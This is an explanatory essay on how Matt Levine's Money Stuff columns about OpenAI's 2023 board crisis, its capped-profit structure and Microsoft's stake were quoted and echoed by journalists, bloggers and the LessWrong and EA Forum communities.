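# How Matt Levine's columns on OpenAI influenced discussion of AI governance

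## What Levine wrote about who controls OpenAI

Matt Levine is an American columnist who writes Money Stuff, a Bloomberg Opinion newsletter on finance and corporate law. He was previously a mergers lawyer at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen and Katz, then an investment banker at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on complex derivatives (Olunkwa, *Matt Levine*, 2026). He joined Bloomberg in 2013. Money Stuff now has hundreds of thousands of readers.

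In November 2023 Levine wrote several columns about OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A charity's directors legally controlled the company, which investors valued at $86 billion. On 17 November the directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. Levine asked whether the directors, who had the legal power, had been in charge all along, or whether Microsoft and the other backers had, since they had supplied the money.

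### The structure and the firing

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and acquired a business because it needed cash. Elon Musk left its board in 2018 and stopped paying for its operations. Altman then had to find the money for huge amounts of computing, and, as Ben Thompson tells it in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, he created a for-profit company with Microsoft as a minority owner. By 2023 the structure had four layers. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, dragonwriter, worked them out from OpenAI's website:

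1. At the top stood OpenAI, Inc., the charity. Its directors, the nonprofit board, owed their duties to its mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) for the benefit of humanity.
2. The charity owned OpenAI GP LLC, a company that existed to manage the for-profit side on the charity's behalf.
3. OpenAI GP controlled a holding company, which belonged to the charity, employees and outside investors.
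4. The holding company and Microsoft together owned OpenAI Global, LLC, which did most of the actual work.

OpenAI also limited what anyone could earn from the business, which it called capped profit. Its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Robert Weissman, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, listed these terms in a *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), the investors also signed an agreement that put the nonprofit's board in charge and committed the business to the nonprofit's charitable purposes.

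So the investors had a claim on profits but no formal control, the power given by law or governing documents, such as the right to appoint and remove directors. The venture capital firms had no board seats and little other influence, as Mathews reported in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (2023), an article for Fortune. But OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centers to train and run its models, which gave Microsoft practical leverage, the power that comes from supplying what a company cannot do without.

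The board announced Altman's dismissal on a Friday, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company. Investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman reinstated. By late Sunday the talks had failed, and the board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and all of OpenAI's staff. On Monday nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and bring Altman back, and on Tuesday night the board largely agreed. An independent review later found a breakdown in trust. Stokel-Walker writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) that the cause of the dispute is still contested three years later.

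### "Controls" or "MONEY"

Levine's first column on the affair came out on Monday 20 November, after the board had fired Altman and appointed Shear, and while the staff were in revolt. OpenAI had published a chart of its structure, on which the board "controls" the for-profit company and Microsoft appears as "minority owner". Levine annotated the chart with the word "MONEY" over Microsoft's stake and asked, "Is control of OpenAI indicated by the word 'controls,' or by the word 'MONEY'?" Tim O'Reilly and Peyton Joyce described the diagram and quoted the question in *The big takeaways from the chaos at OpenAI* (2023), a newsletter from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

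It is a joke, but also fair analysis. OpenAI's chart accurately showed legal rights, including the board's power to fire Altman, which it had used that Friday. But the chart did not show that the company at the bottom would stop working if Microsoft, its minority owner, turned off the computers. Levine put the point as a question, and the answer was still unsettled that Monday.

Levine also imagined the structure working as OpenAI had designed it. In the story, OpenAI's board, with a new chief executive in place, writes the investors a check for their capped return and says "bye". The investors wail and gnash their teeth, but they have no legal recourse because they agreed to these terms. A benign and carefully governed superintelligence then solves humanity's problems, capitalism ends, and nobody wants for anything or needs any Microsoft products. The software developer Simon Willison copied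 the end of the story onto his blog the same day (Willison, 2023).

The fable closely follows the legal terms. Because investors' returns were capped, OpenAI could in principle pay them off, after which all further profit would go to the charity. But the board could dismiss its investors like this only once OpenAI was rich enough not to need them, and in November 2023 it was nowhere near that. It depended on Microsoft for cash and computing power, so its investors' goodwill still mattered, whatever terms they had signed.

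Levine was openly guessing about the directors' motives. In a passage that O'Reilly reproduces, he wrote that they might really have feared an AI apocalypse, at least in part, and he also called those fears "a metaphor for Silicon Valley capitalism". On this reading, the directors saw a chief executive too interested in market share, profits and expansion, and stopped him. They never gave that as their reason. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said afterwards that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company effectively, which is compatible with Levine's guess but does not confirm it.

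In the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, OpenAI warned investors that they "would be wise to view any investment" in the company "in the spirit of a donation", as CLS Blue Sky Blog notes. OpenAI explained that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play" in a world with AGI. The agreement also put the company's duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, a clause that Weissman took from OpenAI's public page about its structure. Levine quoted the donation line in October 2024, in a column about what Microsoft's stake was worth. Later commentary also used the line, but because the words are OpenAI's, a writer who quotes them may never have read Money Stuff.

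### The staff against the board

By the next day the staff letter was out, and Levine, under the heading *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, mostly set Microsoft aside. He proposed treating OpenAI as an ordinary charity whose directors and employees were in an ordinary dispute. He admitted that this was "arguably a silly way to look at the situation", since nobody had really thought of OpenAI as a nonprofit for some years.

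Levine's argument starts from charities in general. A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their main duties to the mission and answer to almost nobody. Employees often care about the mission more than directors do, because they work on it every day and directors only attend occasional meetings. But employees also have rent and student loans to pay, while directors tend to be well off. When the mission conflicts with the conditions of the job, employees may put the job first. His example is a charity that feeds the homeless and has to choose between spending its next dollar on food and spending it on salaries. Economists use the term "agency cost" for the loss an organization suffers when the people who do its work have interests of their own. One purpose of a board is to limit that loss.

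OpenAI's mission makes the problem much worse because it is conditional. The charity existed to build AGI if it could do so safely. If it could not, the right course under its mission would be to stop, even if that meant losing the business. The staff letter had accused the directors of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories plainly thought this damning. Levine replied "Yes!" and wrote that an organization with that mission ought to "delete the code and burn down the building" if it found that its AI was unsafe. He wrote that the directors might have had the facts wrong, but that the principle was sound.

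Levine gave two reasons why the power to stop the work had to rest with directors who did not do it, rather than with the staff. The first was hiring. To be first to AGI, OpenAI had to recruit people with the necessary talent and drive, and such people will usually be keener on AI than the mission calls for. People who were nervous about AGI probably wouldn't be the ones to build it, so OpenAI hires the enthusiasts and keeps an eye on them. The second reason was money. OpenAI's employees could earn millions of dollars a year, and they held equity that a planned sale would soon have let them cash in at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. A board that wiped out that equity for the sake of the mission might be acting nobly, but it would be asking a great deal of the employees.

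Levine was defending the board's role here, not the directors themselves. He called them "outside kibbitzers" and guessed he would bet on the staff being right over them, describing the staff as people who knew what they were talking about but also rather liked building AI. He also doubted, in a parenthesis, that closing OpenAI would achieve much, since competitors would gladly hire everyone who left. This concession weakens his argument more than its placement suggests. If the researchers can continue their work at a competitor, a board that destroys its own company has protected nobody, and the power Levine had just justified is worth much less than it looks.

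Levine also conceded that a nonprofit's staff is generally more essential than its board, which explains why OpenAI's board was losing. If all the employees quit, the organization is in trouble, whereas directors are "pretty replaceable". Directors at many charities are also large donors and can withhold their money, but OpenAI's directors were not large donors. They had only their legal authority to use against the people who supplied the money and labor. The choice between "controls" and "MONEY" was therefore too narrow, because the employees also had leverage. But money contributed to that leverage, since Microsoft's job offer made their threat to leave believable and their equity gave them a reason to make it.

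After a member reposted the column on the investors' forum Mutual Fund Observer, one reader there thought its framing missed the point. A nonprofit's board is legally responsible for keeping the organization within the law, the reader wrote, and playing that down invites corrupt behavior. The complaint is a little unfair to Levine, who spent most of the column explaining why the board's job was necessary. But he did treat the board's authority as a useful arrangement for managing conflicts of interest, and said little about the possible legal consequences if the directors failed to use it.

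After Altman returned, Levine was more willing to say who had won. In his 27 November column, "OpenAI is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit", he concluded that Microsoft could tell the board what to do without having a seat on it. The remark, which Weissman quotes, seems accurate about how the week ended, but it gives Microsoft sole credit for a result that the employees' threat to resign helped bring about.

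### Later columns

Over the next two years Levine turned from who ran OpenAI to who owned it. *Who Owns OpenAI?*, published on 21 October 2024, discussed a negotiation that the Wall Street Journal had reported. OpenAI planned to become a for-profit corporation, and Microsoft, which had invested $13.75 billion, would exchange its claim on profits for ordinary stock. Nobody could say what percentage of the company that claim represented, because it was a waterfall, in which each successive slice of profit is divided differently. Microsoft would receive nothing from the first $194 million, 75% of the next $17.3 billion, and 49% of everything after that until it reached its cap. Above the cap, all the profit would go to the nonprofit.

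Microsoft's share therefore depended on how much money OpenAI would ever make. Levine worked through several cases:

| OpenAI's total lifetime profits | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0% |
| $1 billion | 60% |
| $10 billion | 73.5% |
| $20 billion | about 71% |
| $157 billion | about 51.8% |

At $1 trillion, under a cap he assumed for illustration, the figure drops below 14%. Each side had hired a bank. Morgan Stanley, representing Microsoft, would want to argue for modest profits and a Microsoft stake of around 75%, while Goldman Sachs, representing OpenAI, would want to argue for astronomical profits and a Microsoft stake of perhaps 10%. Levine quoted the donation line in full and assumed it would be on the first page of Goldman's presentation, since a banker who can say that money may soon mean nothing need not worry much about the valuation. Levine, who used to work in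 derivatives at Goldman, wrote that it physically pained him never to have told a client such a thing.

OpenAI had written the sentence to tell investors that the mission came before their returns, but Levine's joke turns it into a bargaining point over the size of a shareholding. In the same issue of Money Stuff, he added some background to the annotated diagram. He recalled that Microsoft had disliked the description "minority owner" for antitrust reasons, and that OpenAI had changed it to "minority economic interest". If the bankers now arrived at 54%, he expected them to round it down to 49%. He also pointed out that OpenAI could become a for-profit company without changing Microsoft's odd claim, but future investors would then struggle to value their own shares. On his account, the old structure was inconvenient because OpenAI needed to sell more stock.

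*Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI* (2025), Levine's column on Musk's February 2025 bid for OpenAI, opens with Musk's earlier purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had asked their bankers only whether the offer was worth more to shareholders than the alternatives. Many employees and users were unhappy with the answer, but the board was not responsible for that. OpenAI's directors in 2023, by contrast, had no shareholders and had to consider OpenAI's mission.

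*OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (May 2025), written as OpenAI revised its plans to restructure, sets out what Levine called his "dumb simple model" of the company. In this model, a nonprofit with a mission controls a for-profit company that employs the people, raises the money, builds the models and sells them. Investors have complicated claims on the for-profit's profits, and all of those claims were capped until shortly before he wrote. The model is the 2023 structure without the intermediate companies, and it keeps control separate from money.

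Levine's columns from late 2025 deal with revenue. *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (2025) returned to a 2019 interview in which Altman said that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, and had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how. That December, *OpenAI Will Own Some Users (Correct)* (2025) repeated Levine's own summary of the plan: "We will create God and then ask it for money." In this plan the superintelligence's first task is to find investors a return, which fits oddly with the 2023 fable, where they are paid off and dismissed once it arrives.

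By early June 2026, Levine was writing about AI companies as borrowers and issuers of stock. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. That week's Money Stuff, his Bloomberg column, described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Lenders could not be sure that Anthropic would exist in five years, so the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover any shortfall on the largest portions of the debt. Like OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic relied on the backing of a much richer company to do what it wanted.

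Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and that an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Levine's old question about who controls OpenAI applies to Anthropic with little change, because the trust formally controls who sits on the board but the company will still need other people's capital.

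### Credited and independent use

Levine was one of many people who saw that weekend that Microsoft's money gave it more control over OpenAI than the structure chart implied. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune wrote on Sunday, a day before Levine's first column, that OpenAI was "essentially handing control to Microsoft" by relying on it for most of its cash and computing, whether or not any document recorded this. Mathews quoted Kahn at 7:53 on Monday morning, hours before Money Stuff normally goes out at around 2 p.m. Thompson, also writing on Monday, took the structure chart directly from OpenAI's website and argued that the board had no leverage because it lacked the capital to be independent.

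These passages are independent uses, meaning they make Levine's point or quote the same OpenAI text with no sign of having taken it from him. A credited use names Levine or reproduces something recognizably his, such as the word "MONEY" on the diagram or the question that went with it. The plain chart and the donation line come from OpenAI, and the idea that money beats legal authority is older than any of these texts, so finding them in someone else's article is not evidence of Levine's influence.

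Only passages that credit Levine are direct evidence of his influence, because only then can we be sure that the writer knew his version. Counting credits will miss some influence, since a writer may absorb an idea from a column and forget where it came from. But counting every similar passage would attribute Kahn's article to Levine's influence, even though the article came first.

Even when a writer credits Levine, the credit may be weak evidence of his influence. Weissman quotes Levine by name in a letter asking California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's charity should be dissolved. But the quotation comes after a list of indications, drawn from news reports and OpenAI's own announcements, that the for-profit side had won, and the legal case rests on California's rules about charitable assets. Weissman could have cut the sentence about Levine and asked for the same investigation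 on the same grounds.

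## How newspapers, newsletters and blogs quoted the columns

### From a question to a verdict

Levine had left open his question about "controls" and "MONEY." Tim O'Reilly and Peyton Joyce answered it in a newsletter they wrote after Altman had returned, which a blogger reposted on 1 December 2023. They wrote that OpenAI was on paper a nonprofit that answered to humanity, but that the past two weeks had proved that "in the end, money always wins."

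The verdict in that sentence is O'Reilly and Joyce's, though a reader could easily credit Levine with all of it because "as Levine argues" appears in the middle. The column they were quoting came out on 20 November, before anyone had won. O'Reilly and Joyce used the verdict to argue for regulation. They thought companies would not voluntarily put safety ahead of profit, so governments should make them disclose more about their models and publish the results.

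Fortune published Maria Aspan's *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (2023) at 12:43 pm on Tuesday 21 November, hours before the board gave way. Aspan quoted Levine's remark that the investors had no governance rights and his next point, "But they have the money", and made those words the refrain of an article about philanthropy in general. The examples include billionaires who had threatened to stop giving to universities over the universities' response to the fighting in Israel and Gaza, and MacKenzie Scott, who gives with no strings attached and has written about the imbalance of power between donors and charities. The article ends by predicting that the nonprofit side of OpenAI will probably lose, because "They don't have the money."

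The prediction was right about that week, but the refrain leaves out part of Levine's argument. In the passage Aspan quoted, he also said that the board could technically run OpenAI forever, but that there would be little point if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft. That argument is about staff as much as money, and it depends on whether the staff would have gone. Business Insider later reported that most of them had no real interest in working for Microsoft, and called the threat "an audacious bluff". If that is right, the board gave in to a threat it might have survived, so the episode doesn't prove that money always wins.

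The software developer Michael Tsai (2023) collected that report and dozens of others in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, a page of extracts that he updated until 2025. On 27 November he added an extract from Levine that contained only the question, and he did not comment on it. In the next extract, which suggests an answer, Lucas Ropek wrote that one of OpenAI's two sides had overpowered the other and hinted that "it was the money side".

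Some of Tsai's other extracts don't fit the verdict. While Altman still seemed bound for Microsoft, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that Microsoft had been much better off on the morning of the firing, when it was due most of OpenAI's profits and could still treat any embarrassment as OpenAI's problem. The columnist Dave Lee attributed the outcome to the power and popularity of a founder, and noted that Altman held no stock in the company. Lee's explanation makes it hard to choose between Levine's two words, because Altman had also lost his formal control, yet the staff and the investors both wanted him back.

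In CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), Mathew Ingram also stopped short of calling Altman's return a complete victory. Altman and Brockman had lost their board seats, and the new directors had agreed to investigate the firing. But Ingram thought the people who wanted to speed up AI research had come out ahead.

### Jokes, summaries and figures

Other writers quoted Levine without discussing his argument about control. On 20 November, Willison posted the end of Levine's hypothetical, labeled it as such, and added no comment. The board wins in that extract, so anyone who read Levine only on Willison's blog would have seen roughly the opposite of what Aspan's readers saw a day later.

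Willison was already in the habit of quoting Levine. Posts tagged with Levine's name on Willison's blog include one from 2021 about buying a fifth of a picture of a dog and one from May 2023 about companies that fail to warn shareholders what AI could do to their business. On 21 June 2024, Willison quoted a second passage on OpenAI, again without comment. In it, Levine observed that OpenAI was founded to build AGI safely, away from outside commercial pressure, and that every so often "it shoots out a new AI firm" that promises to do the same away from the commercial pressure at OpenAI. This is arguably a better summary of the problem than the fable, because it suggests that the pressure follows the work from one company to the next.

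The journalist Dan Tynan, in *The future of AI is the revenge of Clippy*, also quoted Levine on Monday 20 November, and called him "always droll". In the paragraph Tynan quoted, Levine wrote that the board had apparently fired Altman because it felt that he was commercializing OpenAI's products too aggressively and that this made a rogue AI more likely. This explanation was disputed from the start. When Shear took over as interim chief executive, he said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

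Tynan's subtitle suggests that Microsoft might end up controlling the most powerful AI, but his article says that the company, which had committed more than $10 billion, apparently had no power over the board's decisions. Both statements were defensible that Monday. Tynan later added a note at the top reading "Never mind" and referred readers to Max Read for the full story.

Max Read, in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama*, published after the announcement of Altman's return, came closer to Levine's argument than Tynan did, but it is harder to establish that he drew on Levine. Read argued that a nonprofit's biggest donors can set its priorities whatever its legal structure. OpenAI's biggest "donor" was a for-profit software company that was legally an investor and could expect a return. Read called the result "an extremely unstable nonprofit".

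Read credits Levine's first column, "Who Controls OpenAI?", in his list of further reading, so he knew of it. But he also lists Ben Thompson's article, and he presents the point about donors as something anyone who has worked at an ordinary nonprofit would recognize, so his argument may not draw on Levine at all. Read's conclusion is more careful than those in Fortune and the O'Reilly newsletter. He thought OpenAI had to pay close attention to what Microsoft wanted, but he did not think Microsoft's investment had put it in charge, because Microsoft had to pay close attention to the board.

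In late 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cited Levine's estimate that the old profit cap was about $272 billion. Mowshowitz compared this with reports that OpenAI hoped to go public at a valuation of $1 trillion. A valuation is what buyers will pay today for future profits, so a company worth $1 trillion ought to earn more than that over its life. Much of that profit would then have exceeded the cap and gone to the nonprofit.

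Mowshowitz also quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely, who considered a far more extreme case. Using the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth, Lovely valued OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, with less than 1% going to Microsoft and most of the rest to the nonprofit. Lovely quoted the donation line too, but attributed it to OpenAI. The post takes only a number from Levine, and the accusation of theft in its title is Mowshowitz's own.

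### The defense of the board

Most of these writers used the first column. None of them included Levine's defense of the board's job, which appeared in the second column a day later. Members of Mutual Fund Observer saw that defense in a repost on their forum. The member who posted it introduced Levine's text as a fascinating look at the influence of money and profit against the restrictions that serious safety requires.

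Most of the replies were about other things. One member blamed the old board's even split between three OpenAI employees and three outsiders, and wanted new bylaws. The reader who objected that a board is legally responsible for the organization was also worried about tax. This reader said that the Internal Revenue Service asks charities detailed questions about who controls them, and that OpenAI's charity could be in trouble if people from the for-profit side held a majority on its board. Another member answered that Howard Hughes's medical charity had once owned a defense contractor and the tax authorities had done nothing. Someone else thought American limits on AI would make no difference, since governments such as North Korea's would build it as a weapon anyway. That is close to Levine's concession about competitors hiring the staff, although the member did not refer to it. Nobody discussed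 his claim that the directors could be right to destroy the company.

Other writers had already defended the board independently of Levine. Thompson wrote on the Monday that the board's responsibility was not to make money, and that the directors were entitled to fire Altman if they believed he was failing the mission. Tsai quoted that passage at length a week before he quoted Levine, so the defense of the board on his page came from Thompson rather than Levine.

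Casey Newton made a similar case the same day in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Less than two months earlier, he had asked Helen Toner on stage at a conference whether she would really stop OpenAI's work if circumstances called for it, and she had not answered. Newton now wrote that the board's job was "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money" in favor of safe development. He also suspected that Altman's outside ventures, including plans for an AI chip company, conflicted with a mission of caution.

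But Newton thought the directors also had a duty to look after OpenAI as an institution, and that they had "failed entirely" at it. Levine's second column is hard to reconcile with such a duty. If the mission can require a board to destroy the company, then damage to the company does not by itself show that the board failed, and the dispute is about whether the directors had good enough reasons. People outside OpenAI could not tell, because the directors had barely explained themselves. Newton's complaint is strongest about this silence, which he thought had let Altman become the hero of the story.

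### The same conclusion without Levine

In *No one person should be trusted here*, written when Altman's return looked likely, the AI researcher Gary Marcus quoted Jeremy Kahn's sentence about OpenAI handing control to Microsoft and his description of the structure as "basically a time bomb". Readers of Marcus's newsletter could therefore see the argument about money and control without coming across Levine.

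Thompson's concern also predates Levine's column. He had drafted a paragraph about OpenAI's "bizarre corporate structure" for an article on its developer conference earlier that month, but cut it. His 20 November Stratechery piece described another source of practical leverage that the word "MONEY" does not cover. Microsoft held a perpetual license to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, including its source code and trained models. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much of the same work.

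Not everyone concluded from OpenAI's structure chart that Microsoft was in control. While the staff letter was still gathering signatures, Sherwood News followed the chart from top to bottom and reported that the board had ultimate control. An explainer in Fortune (2023) the same day treated the investors' lack of a say as odd and in need of explanation. By contrast, a writer in the New Statesman (2023) said the structure gave the directors a power "they would never really be able to exercise". The directors did exercise it, but they could not keep their decision in place.

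Dates are less useful for judging Levine's influence on articles published after the board had lost, because by then anyone could have read him. Katharina Pistor, a professor at Columbia Law School, drew the broadest lesson in *In AI, capital wins again*, published in the Jordan Times. Pistor quoted directly from OpenAI's operating agreement, which warned that investors could lose everything they put in. Pistor argued that the warning had not deterred Microsoft because the company was less interested in dividends than in OpenAI's products and the people who made them. Pistor compared the affair with BlackRock's retreat from its climate promises and with banks that rely on governments to rescue them, and wrote that if states cannot stand up to capital, a small nonprofit "never stood a chance". Pistor's 2019 book about law and capital is a more likely source for this argument than Levine's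 newsletter.

Brian Merchant, in a Los Angeles Times column that O'Reilly and Joyce quoted, expected technology giants seeking revenue to override concerns about AI safety every time. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed "raw money power" and said Microsoft's new nonvoting board seat would let the company influence everything OpenAI did. Neither piece shows any sign of drawing on Levine, and the view was common enough by late November that both writers could have reached it without him.

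These writers agreed on who had won but disagreed about what should follow. Thompson concluded that a for-profit corporation is the right way to organize a company, and repeated his opposition to calls for regulation. O'Reilly and Joyce wanted regulation because they did not trust companies. Pistor doubted that even states could hold out. Levine's question is compatible with all three positions, which probably made it easy to quote. Quoting it therefore did not necessarily mean accepting any view of his about how to govern AI.

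### Reach among writers and readers

The credited uses show that technology writers were reading Levine and repeating him, some within hours. Only Aspan wrote for a large news outlet. The rest had blogs or newsletters and often read each other. Ingram's review of the affair for CJR, a magazine about journalism, quotes the Atlantic and the analyst Benedict Evans but not Levine, so a well-informed account of that fortnight could leave him out.

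Very few of Money Stuff's readers said publicly what they thought of the columns. Some of the rest may have changed their minds about nonprofit boards, and others may simply have enjoyed the joke. Quotations don't show how the columns affected these readers, and no known survey of public trust in nonprofit control of AI companies includes a question about Levine's columns.

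## How LessWrong and the EA Forum used the columns

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its members were arguing about the dangers of AGI long before ChatGPT. The EA Forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good and treats AI risk as one of its main causes. Many members of both forums already followed OpenAI closely. Two of the four directors left on the board after the firing, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA.

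### The first LessWrong post

Zvi Mowshowitz posted *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* to LessWrong at 10:30 a.m. New York time on Monday 20 November 2023. The post lists what he thought people knew for sure, starting with OpenAI's corporate structure and its warning to investors of "zero obligation to ever turn a profit".

Levine's first column came out the same day, probably about four hours later. The exact time is uncertain, but Bloomberg's pages for *Who Owns OpenAI?* and Levine's May 2025 column both give times between 2 and 3 p.m. New York time.

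Even if Levine was unusually early that Monday, Mowshowitz didn't need his column to learn about OpenAI's structure. It was on OpenAI's website, and Mathews had written about it in Fortune more than two hours before the LessWrong post. It is less certain that the forum already had the donation line. That line and the warning about profit both come from OpenAI's operating agreement, but Mowshowitz paraphrases only the warning in his own words.

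Mowshowitz also asked much the same question as Levine: "Where does the power ultimately lie?" He wondered whether a corporate structure could help or whether commercial interests would win in the end. His list of possible answers was longer than Levine's two words and included the charismatic leader, the people a company hires and its culture. Elsewhere in the post, he described Altman as very good at fights for corporate control. Levine's version is funnier but leaves out Altman's hold over the staff.

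Some readers also made the arguments of Levine's second column without crediting him. The staff letter complained that the board thought destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, and one LessWrong commenter found the board's position "very prudent". Another compared a company destroyed for the sake of its mission to a cell that dies rather than turning cancerous. On Mowshowitz's site, a reader wrote that if a nonprofit lab slowed down, a giant company would offer its staff almost any amount of money to leave. Levine had conceded the same point about competitors.

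Others were less impressed with the directors. One commenter compared them to someone who campaigns for fire sprinklers, shouts "fire", floods the building and then won't say where the fire was. The commenter wrote that people will naturally think about taking away that person's access to the sprinklers. This is a better objection to the board than the staff letter's, because the commenter accepts that the directors needed their power and questions whether they used it responsibly.

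### What gwern expected Levine to enjoy

Levine's name does come up in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, where the pseudonymous essayist gwern wrote that "Matt Levine will love all this once he catches up." The remark is an aside in a long comment about a Wall Street Journal report on messages between OpenAI executives. Two days before the firing, the executives had discussed how to distance the company from EA. Their channel included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. In gwern's theory, the messages showed Sutskever that Altman had not been candid about why he wanted Toner off the board. Someone familiar with Altman's side later said that Altman had handled the matter clumsily but had not tried to manipulate the board.

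The aside shows that gwern knew Levine's work and expected other LessWrong members to know it too, but gwern didn't take any argument from Levine. The phrase "once he catches up" implies that Levine knew less about the story than gwern did at that point, and would enjoy it when he got to it.

On 3 December, gwern posted an account of the board's power in *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023), one of the EA Forum's threads about the firing. The account spread well beyond the forum. Many people were asking how the directors had let Altman take over OpenAI, but gwern asked how they had ever had the power to fire him, and answered "because he gave it to them". Altman had co-founded OpenAI, designed its for-profit arm and voted for the directors. He had also invited Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to EA, to take a board seat and donate about $30 million, which gwern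 thought Altman could have covered himself. According to gwern, Altman did all this sincerely, then changed his mind when OpenAI became enormously valuable.

Other members disputed parts of this history. Ryan Carey thought that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had probably helped design the structure. Carey also thought that Altman had never knowingly handed the board to people worried about AI doom, and that they came close to a majority only because other directors left and Sutskever changed sides. Wei Dai suggested that Altman might have set up the board to restrain his future self, or that giving power to EA had once brought him status but no longer did.

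Levine had asked whether legal power or money controls a company. The EA Forum discussion added that Altman may have given the directors the legal power they later used against him. If gwern is right, the board had good reason to trust Altman for as long as it did, but very little to rely on once it stopped trusting him.

In a footnote, gwern imagined OpenAI's planners failing to notice that success would leave each employee with $10 million or even $100 million of something like stock, while the directors held none. Levine had made a similar point about the employees' equity on 21 November. Gwern evidently read Levine and may have borrowed the point from him. But gwern's account also mentions an argument on Twitter, shortly before the firing, over whether OpenAI's nonprofit legally owned the for-profit. That was before any of Levine's columns on the affair, so gwern did not need them to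 see that the structure mattered.

Much of the other discussion on the EA Forum was about the damage to EA's reputation, and several members compared the affair to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by the movement's best-known donor. One commenter defended the directors, arguing that their duty was to the mission and that they had to keep OpenAI worth billions only if that helped the mission. The commenter also argued that the board had always reassured people who would otherwise distrust a company trying to build AGI, and that directors who no longer trusted the chief executive would still be vouching for him if they did nothing.

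No one is known to have credited Levine on the EA Forum, either in the threads about the firing or in later posts about OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that members weren't reading him. Search engines miss many forum comments, and a search for Levine's name misses posts that only link to Money Stuff. The annotated diagram is a picture, so a text search misses it too unless someone has described it. Most people who read a forum also never post on it.

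### Where the $272 billion came from

The forums drew on Levine for finance. Mowshowitz's October 2025 post on OpenAI's restructuring, which appeared in his newsletter and on LessWrong, cites Levine's $272 billion estimate.

The number comes from a footnote to *Who Owns OpenAI?*, and it is easy to misread. It isn't the most that investors could take out of OpenAI. It is the total profit OpenAI would have to make before Microsoft reached its own cap. The Money Stuff footnote gets there as follows:

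1. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion. If its cap was ten times that, it could receive $137.5 billion.
2. From OpenAI's first $17.5 billion of profit, Microsoft would get about $13 billion, which left $124.5 billion to go.
3. After that it would get 49% of each further dollar, so OpenAI would have to earn another $254.1 billion.
4. Adding the first $17.5 billion gives $271.6 billion.

The arithmetic is correct, but it starts from a guess about Microsoft's cap. Levine wrote that he had "no idea what Microsoft's cap is" and that there might be several, since Microsoft had invested at different times. He chose ten times because it seemed about right, and he presumed that Microsoft's cap could not be as high as the first investors' cap of 100 times, which would come to $1.4 trillion for Microsoft.

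Rose Chan Loui runs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school. In a late 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization connected with EA, she said that the cap on Microsoft's returns was 100 times its investment. Her host, Rob Wiblin, had heard from one person that the nonprofit's turn to collect would come at $200 billion, and from others that it would come at $1 trillion.

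This disagreement matters far more to the nonprofit than to anyone else. Under the terms Levine used, it would get 2% of profits between $17.5 billion and the point where Microsoft reached its cap, then everything above that. Leaving aside other investors' caps and any later fundraising, those terms give the nonprofit the following amounts:

| OpenAI's total lifetime profits | Nonprofit's share, tenfold cap | Nonprofit's share, hundredfold cap |
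|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $1 trillion | about $733 billion | about $20 billion |
| $3 trillion | about $2.73 trillion | about $259 billion |

Mowshowitz thought Levine's estimate was too low and said anyone using it would have to account for stock sold since. He still found it obvious that most of OpenAI's future profits had belonged to the nonprofit. That is true with a tenfold cap once profits get much beyond $500 billion, but with a hundredfold cap OpenAI would have to make about $5.5 trillion before the nonprofit got half. Mowshowitz expected most of OpenAI's possible profits to come from futures in which it made more than $1 trillion, so his conclusion could survive a higher cap, but it would then depend much more on extreme success.

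### The argument over compensation

The San Francisco Chronicle and others had called the deal a win for the nonprofit, which kept some control and 26% of the stock, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Mowshowitz replied that they were comparing the deal with OpenAI's previous plan, which would have left the nonprofit with far less. He wanted to compare it with what the nonprofit already had, and he used Levine's estimate as a rough figure for the point at which its large share of the profits began. He estimated the loss at more than $250 billion and thought a figure over $500 billion was plausible, but he left the full calculation to others.

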